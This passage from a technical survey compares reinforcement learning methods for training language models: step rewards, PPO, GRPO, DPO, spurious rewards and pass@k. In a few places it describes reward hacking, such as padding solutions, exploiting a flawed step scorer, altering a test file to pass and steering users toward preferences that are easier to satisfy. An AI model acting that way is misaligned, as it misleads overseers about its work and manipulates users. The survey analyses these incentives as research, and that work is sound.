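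One way to make a prover is to give the policy $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ then becomes a prover that succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one, the provers compare as follows:

| Attempts ($K$) | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
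|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This fits their finding that values of $K$ above one but not too large work best. They also found that a prover weaker than the policy can help.

For any prover, progress over a whole solution adds up to the final result minus the starting chance of success. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed it, the intermediate values would cancel and the prover would make no difference on average. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the prover does matter, but the usual guarantee that reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't automatically apply.

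With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, beam search on progress scores was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. The search procedure also changed, so it isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the scores. In RL, adding progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome reward models and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier step rewards with automatic labels had raised accuracy by only 1 to 2%, so this is the strongest result for step scores in training.

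### Dividing up a reward that already exists

Some methods divide the final reward among the tokens instead of using step labels. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal state behind the score. If "It is blue" has a reward of 2 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, they receive 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

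Because the shares add up to the original reward, the ranking of finished answers doesn't change. Any such division can at most make learning faster or steadier, and Chan and colleagues report both, as well as better final policies in some practical cases. But attention weights are never negative, so if the Mars solution gets a final reward of -1, every token gets some of the blame, including those in the correct first step.

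*RED* (2024) instead rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score, so the reward can be positive for one step and negative for the next. This requires scoring unfinished answers, which most reward models were not trained on. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance. It divides the reward among pieces of text according to their Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each piece's average marginal contribution to the score. All three methods inherit the reward model's mistakes, so if it overrates padding, they will reward the padded tokens.

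### Learning step rewards from expert solutions

IRL offers another way to avoid step labels. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert solutions and looks for token rewards that would explain them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expert solutions, four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems.

In each round, the policy writes four solutions and a verifier checks the results. The method adds the correct solutions to the expert's, then trains the reward model to raise its average token reward on this combined group and lower it on the failed solutions. This update comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which requires samples from the best policy under the current reward. That policy is unavailable, so the method weights each failed solution by exp(reward) divided by the policy's probability of writing it. Failed solutions therefore count most when the reward model scores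 them highly and the policy rarely writes them. The policy then trains on the verifier's score plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The PRIME method trains an implicit reward on final results and uses it to score tokens.

| Method | 3B, mathematics | 3B, code | 4B, mathematics | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
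| Original model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on the expert's solutions | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RL on final results only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| RL with Math-Shepherd's step rewards | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the best average in every column, but its lead in mathematics is fragile. The paper's text puts the smaller model's gain over RL on final results at 2.8 points, while its table shows 1.8. Most of that comes from AIME 2024, where the two methods differ by two problems out of 30. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 samples per problem, the lead shrank to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

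The expert's solutions may also contribute less than the method's name suggests. Without the policy's own correct solutions in the expert group, the smaller model averaged 31.7 in mathematics, the same as with RL on final results. The gains in code are larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points, but Wu and colleagues ran these two checks only on mathematics. Training also took about 50% longer.

A more encouraging experiment used only problems that the original 4B model couldn't solve. RL that rewarded only final results made almost no progress for a long time, because nearly every attempt got a reward of zero. With the learned step rewards, accuracy began to rise early and ended higher.

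### Ranking is safer than training

Choosing among finished solutions uses the step scores once, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit flaws in a process reward model without reasoning any better. Step scores also create a new incentive to pad solutions if the developer adds them up. If every sound step scores 0.95, a correct solution with four steps gets 3.8, and the same solution with six harmless restatements added gets 9.5. Averaging the scores or taking the lowest would remove this incentive. Scoring each step by how much it raises the chance of success would too, since a restatement hardly changes that chance.

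The obvious argument against taking the risk of scoring steps is that DeepSeek-R1 made large gains in competition mathematics without any reward for individual steps. This shows that step scores aren't necessary when a program can check the answer, but they may still have helped, since there was no matching training run with step scores to compare. DeepSeek's starting model could also already solve some of the problems, so it could learn from rewards for final answers. Step scores should help most when almost every attempt fails, as in rePIRL's experiment on hard problems.

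### Long tasks with tools

Failure becomes more likely as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete 36% of tasks with 50 actions, but fewer than 2% of those with 200. An outcome reward would be zero on almost all of the 200-action tasks.

Step labels are also harder to get for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, unlike in mathematics, it's often unclear whether a single action is correct, so process reward models for agents have to estimate this from the task's outcome. Opening the wrong file first, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to explore. Labeling every action in a 50-action task with eight continuations each would take 400 partial runs. A developer can continue a partial mathematics solution as many times as they like, but can't return an agent to the point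 before it sent an email.

Estimating step scores from outcomes also gives up one of the main safety arguments for scoring steps. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people judge each action on its merits, an agent gains nothing from manipulating the result, for example by steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Progress scores bring that incentive back because they reward any step that makes success more likely. If a model can pass its tests by altering the test file, it gets a high score for doing so.

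*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps by program instead. Each operation declares the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, and a program checks that each step complies. This needs no labels and leaves no learned step scorer to exploit. But the program checks only the form of the output, so if an agent asked to book a flight to Oslo returned a valid booking for Lisbon, the step could still pass.

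The evidence does not yet fully support the argument, because the experiments above mostly concern mathematics and short programs. Wu and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work.

### A fairer comparison

When comparing how well outcome and process reward models rank solutions, researchers should use the same candidates and search procedure for both. They should also test whether the process reward model finds the mistake, since it can pick the right solution while marking the wrong steps as mistakes. The ProcessBench benchmark is suitable for this because it tests whether a model can identify the earliest mistake in a mathematical solution.

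The most useful control for training would shuffle a reward model's step scores among the steps of each solution, keeping the totals the same. One policy would train on the original scores, another on the shuffled scores, and a third on final results alone. If the shuffled scores worked as well as the originals, better credit assignment couldn't explain any gain over the third policy. All three policies should get the same amount of computation, including any used to produce the labels, and train until accuracy levels off. If the third eventually matched the accuracy of the first, step scores would speed up training without improving the final model.

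The researchers should run this on problems that the starting model sometimes solves and on long agent tasks that it almost never completes, in a simulated environment they can reset after any action. Experts should also read a sample of the successful attempts, because two policies with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often their reasoning is sound.

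## Which reinforcement learning methods carry over to text

Developers took most of their methods for training language models from games and robotics, where RL had its first successes. Sun and van der Schaar compare these tasks and conclude that no single algorithm is best for all of them:

| Task | Actions available at each step | Are the results of an action known in advance? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
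| Atari games | About 10 | No | Mostly frequent |
| Board games such as Go | About 100 | Yes | At the end |
| Robot walking | Continuous movements | No | Frequent |
| Text | Up to about a million tokens | Yes | At the end, and noisy if people supplied it |

A language model can already write a sensible answer before RL starts, whereas an Atari agent usually begins by pressing buttons at random. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that such a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the huge number of possible actions matters much less than it seems to.

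### One action or many

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, is the simplest way to train a policy on a reward. The policy writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, the answer gets a reward $R$, and the developer changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\left(R(x,y) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The baseline $b$ estimates the usual reward, so answers with rewards above it become more probable and those with rewards below it become less probable. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but it makes the updates much less noisy. If the three Mars answers had rewards of 102, 101 and 99 and the baseline were zero, sampling the wrong answer C would make C more probable, and the policy would need samples of A and B to correct this.

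The formula treats writing the whole answer as a single action followed by a reward, which RL researchers call a bandit problem. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF is a bandit problem because the reward model scores only finished answers and each added token changes the text in a fully predictable way.

Treating each token as an action, rather than the whole answer, makes little difference. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE on whole answers weights the gradient of every token's log-probability by the same amount, $R - b$. A token-level method credits each token with all the reward that comes after it, which is also $R$ when there is one reward at the end and no discounting. Apart from the KL penalty, the only difference is that a token-level baseline can depend on the text so far.

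The average reward is higher after a good opening, so a baseline that accounts for the opening can distinguish a good continuation from a lucky start. This should help most in long tasks and in conversations, where the reward also depends on how the user replies. REINFORCE still works on average in a conversation, but it credits or blames the model for the effect of the user's mood on the reward.

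### Value networks and PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its token-level baseline from a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. For the Mars prompt, the policy's average reward is 0.6 before the first token and about 1.29 after "Blue", the first token of answers A and B. The score for "Blue" can be the difference, 0.69, or it can be the finished answer's reward minus 0.6, which is 1.4 for A and 0.4 for B. The scores from finished answers also average 0.69 under the policy, but they vary more.

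The first method relies on the network's predictions being accurate. If the network wrongly predicts a reward of 0 after "Blue", the token scores -0.6 and the policy learns to avoid it. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on these predictions, from fully ($\lambda = 0$) to only as a baseline for the actual reward ($\lambda = 1$). Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward after training rose steadily with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1.

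PPO also limits how far each batch of samples can move the policy. It divides a token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. This clipping prevents destructive updates, but in these experiments it applied to less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4. RLOO is REINFORCE with several samples per prompt, using the average reward of the other samples as each sample's baseline. RAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best of the samples.

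| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level, value network as baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The third and fourth rows are close, so the value network did little harm as a baseline. Relying on its predictions seems to have hurt PPO. The network also takes up memory. PPO can require four models at once (the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network), while REINFORCE doesn't need the value network.

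But answer length may explain much of the difference in win rates in the Llama column. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, the token-level method's 39, REINFORCE's 47 and RLOO's 61. The win rates rise in the same order, and judges often favor longer answers. The PPO run may also have been badly tuned, since its replies were very short for a dialogue task. The results are therefore better evidence that simple methods can work for text than that PPO cannot.

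### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, also does without a value network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which replaces $R - b$ for all of its tokens. Suppose the policy writes A once, B twice and C once. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 1.09:

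| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus average | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| C | -1 | -1.75 | -2.33 | -1.61 |

With four samples, RLOO's column is always 4/3 times the third column, so RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Both methods remove the unknown constant that a learned reward can add to every score for a prompt, but the division also removes the scale of the scores. If a reward model gave these answers 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.00, their GRPO advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. This would help if the reward model were accurate but its scores barely differed. If the four answers were equally good, though, it would turn meaningless differences into full-sized updates.

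GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. In the form given in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), its objective also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer, which does little to discourage long wrong answers.

The choice among these algorithms may not matter much when a program checks the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on mathematics with six of them, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. They measured how far each trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell short of the share of problems that the original model could solve in 256 attempts. On new problems of the same kind, the shortfall ranged only from 42.6 percentage points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. PPO, an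 outlier in dialogue, fell within this range.

### Discounting

Discounting carries over in principle, but it has awkward effects on text. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a reward of 2 shrinks to 0.10 after 3,000 tokens, so a policy would have to avoid long reasoning unless it greatly improved the answer. Discounting also encourages stalling when an answer is likely to be bad, because a reward of -1 counts as -0.74 after 300 tokens but only -0.05 after 3,000. Answers always end, which removes the usual mathematical need for discounting, and Ahmadian and colleagues set the factor to 1. A developer who wants shorter answers can instead subtract a small amount per token, which penalizes length equally in good and bad answers.

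### Exploration

A policy can learn only from the answers it samples. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, have worked in games with rare rewards. They carry over poorly to text because unfamiliar text is easy to produce and usually worthless. Language models explore by sampling from the probabilities they already assign to text, so a strong starting policy makes RL possible but also limits which answers are tried. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples contains a correct solution 0.8% of the time, and a group of 32 about 3%.

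Yue and colleagues tried several ways to keep the trained model's answers varied. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly increased the model's coverage, the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. Sampling from it at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, also helped a little. In both cases, the original model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. A small KL penalty made the trained model's coverage much worse, which is surprising because the penalty should keep it close to the original.

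### Search during decoding

Go programs combine learned evaluations with a search over future moves, which is possible because the rules say exactly what each move will do. Text has the same property. A decoder (the procedure that picks each token) could therefore consult a score for partial answers and leave the language model's parameters alone. If $V^*(s)$ is the value of the text so far, as defined for DPO's token scores, the decoder should pick the token $a$, which leads to $s'$, with probability

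$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

For the Mars prompt, the values were 1.08 at the start, 1.40 after "Blue" and -1 after "Deep". The reference policy opens with "Blue" 70% of the time, and the formula raises this to 96%. The best policy under the KL penalty opens with "Blue" exactly as often, so guided decoding with perfect values gives the same answers as perfect training.

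In practice, the values are estimates, and most reward models are not trained to score unfinished answers. Scoring candidates at every token is also slow. Trying 20 tokens at each position of a 500-token answer means scoring 10,000 partial texts, while best-of-16 scores 16 finished ones. Searching over whole reasoning steps takes less computation, and Setlur and colleagues' beam search outperformed ranking finished solutions. But DPO-trained summarizers got worse when the search used more than five beams, so more search also finds more text that the score wrongly rates highly.

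### Why train through a reward at all?

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, while RLHF first fits a reward model to them and then uses it to train the policy. This extra step can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is fitted only to the comparisons, and it is the reward model that labels the policy's new samples.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The main condition is that the set of possible reward models matches the set of possible policies, so that every reward is the log-probability (or log-ratio) of some policy. In the Mars example, the differences between the best policy's log-ratios equaled the differences between the rewards, so fitting either one to the comparisons leads to the same policy.

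The longer route did better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used DPO's loss for both routes, so the difference couldn't come from the optimizer. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. The reward model was trained from the same starting point and on the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO. Online training still scored 10 to 12 points higher when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and it also improved policies that had already been trained with ordinary DPO.

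They tested five explanations and found none of them sufficient:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
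| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalize better to new answers | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which needs its own explanation |

### Is checking simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will become accurate sooner, and RL then only has to find a policy that scores well under it. DPO lacks this advantage because its token scores already include the value of everything that could follow, so learning them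 is as hard as learning the policy.

If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the online advantage shrank to about 1 point. They also tried replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model for this would have to encode the reference summary, and a model that had encoded it could copy it out. Online training brought no gain, although another round of ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

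The ROUGE-L test can also be read another way, because a reward model that can't predict the hidden reference will rank summaries badly, and a bad reward model wouldn't help under any of the explanations. Razin and colleagues' results also challenge the theory, because their implicit reward model could recognize valid routes through a graph without being able to write any. They attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to exact wording instead. But wording should matter at least as much in a two-word summary, where the online advantage nearly vanished, so that result favors Swamy and colleagues. Their theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but it stayed about the same at every dataset size they tried.

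### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after RL looks like evidence that the reward was good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that it may not be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where it started at 49.4%:

| The model gets a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
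| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decides) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and they make GRPO's advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from training on them to clipping. If the probability ratio is limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but clipping stops downward pushes at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.012 in one round. Random pushes therefore tend to make common choices more common. When the team removed clipping, which Ahmadian and colleagues had found harmless to remove in their own experiments, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

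This only helps if the model's habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and 61% of those solutions were correct. Accuracy was much lower without code (the paper gives both 28% and 35%). Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without training, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models.

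Some of the gain may reflect a poor starting prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points, nearly as much as the random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which is easy to try.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes spurious rewards as switching the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this account. Random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, all the alternatives to correct rewards changed scores by between -0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead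 emphasizes how clipped updates change the randomness of the model's choices, and reports using training data that its authors believe Qwen hadn't seen. Memorization and clipping could both contribute to the gains.

The content of the reward still matters. Correct rewards gave the largest gain, helped models that spurious rewards didn't help, and eventually led Qwen to use less code as its reasoning in words improved. But a gain on a Qwen model alone is poor evidence that a new reward works. PARED's best results, for example, came from Qwen2.5-3B, and a run with random rewards would have shown how much of the improvement depended on what its discriminators learned.

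### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Yue and colleagues asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

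Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better on the first attempt in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, but the original models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems, they found at least one with valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports these findings with evidence that RL makes a model's most successful reasoning patterns more frequent.

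Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the place in the text where the improvement happens. RL had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed:

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
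| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model's own top choice wherever the two differ, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. This counts somewhat against the bandit view, which treats an answer as one action. That view may be good enough for training, but the useful changes are concentrated in a few places, and better credit assignment might find them faster. The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the loss of variety isn't necessary for the higher accuracy. The mixed method needs both models at every step, so it is useful as a diagnostic tool but impractical for generating text.

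Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the sharpening theory, in which RL only makes probable answers more probable. They sampled from the original model's probabilities raised to the fourth power. This added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL must therefore change the probabilities more selectively, even if every token it makes more likely was already available to the original model.

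*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title, contrary to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, that curriculum RL can take models beyond what the original could do. In curriculum RL, problems usually get harder as training goes on. The rePIRL experiment on problems that the original model couldn't solve also suggests that RL can do this, though a model that fails in a few attempts might succeed in a thousand.

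The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so saying that it couldn't solve a problem before training can only mean that it couldn't solve it in a given number of attempts. Improvements on individual steps also multiply over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the task rises from one in a million to 12%. The original model could already do each step half the time, but anyone using the trained model would say that it had learned to do something new.

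### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To compare algorithms, researchers should give each the same reward, the same number of samples and the same amount of tuning, then have people judge answers of similar length. They should include long conversations, where replies are unpredictable and a value network is most likely to help enough to justify its extra computation. If REINFORCE won there as well, the evidence for the bandit view would be much stronger.

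Testing the theory about checking and writing requires a task in which one can be made harder without changing the difficulty of the other or the length of the answer. Researchers could use maze-like puzzles, varying the number of junctions while keeping the rule for a valid route the same, and measure the reward model's accuracy at each size. If the theory is right, online training's lead over DPO should grow as routes become harder to find. If the lead grew only when the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward for some other reason, such as unfamiliar wording, Razin and colleagues' explanation would fit better.

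A test of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities should use problems newer than the model's training data and cover several model families. For each family, it should compare the trained model with one trained on random rewards and with the original model, well prompted. The strongest evidence would come from problems that the original model fails to solve in, say, 100,000 attempts. Training should use easier problems of the same kind, so that the model gets some reward to learn from. If the trained model then solved the hard problems in a handful of attempts, and the one trained on random rewards didn't, the improvement would have to come from the reward.
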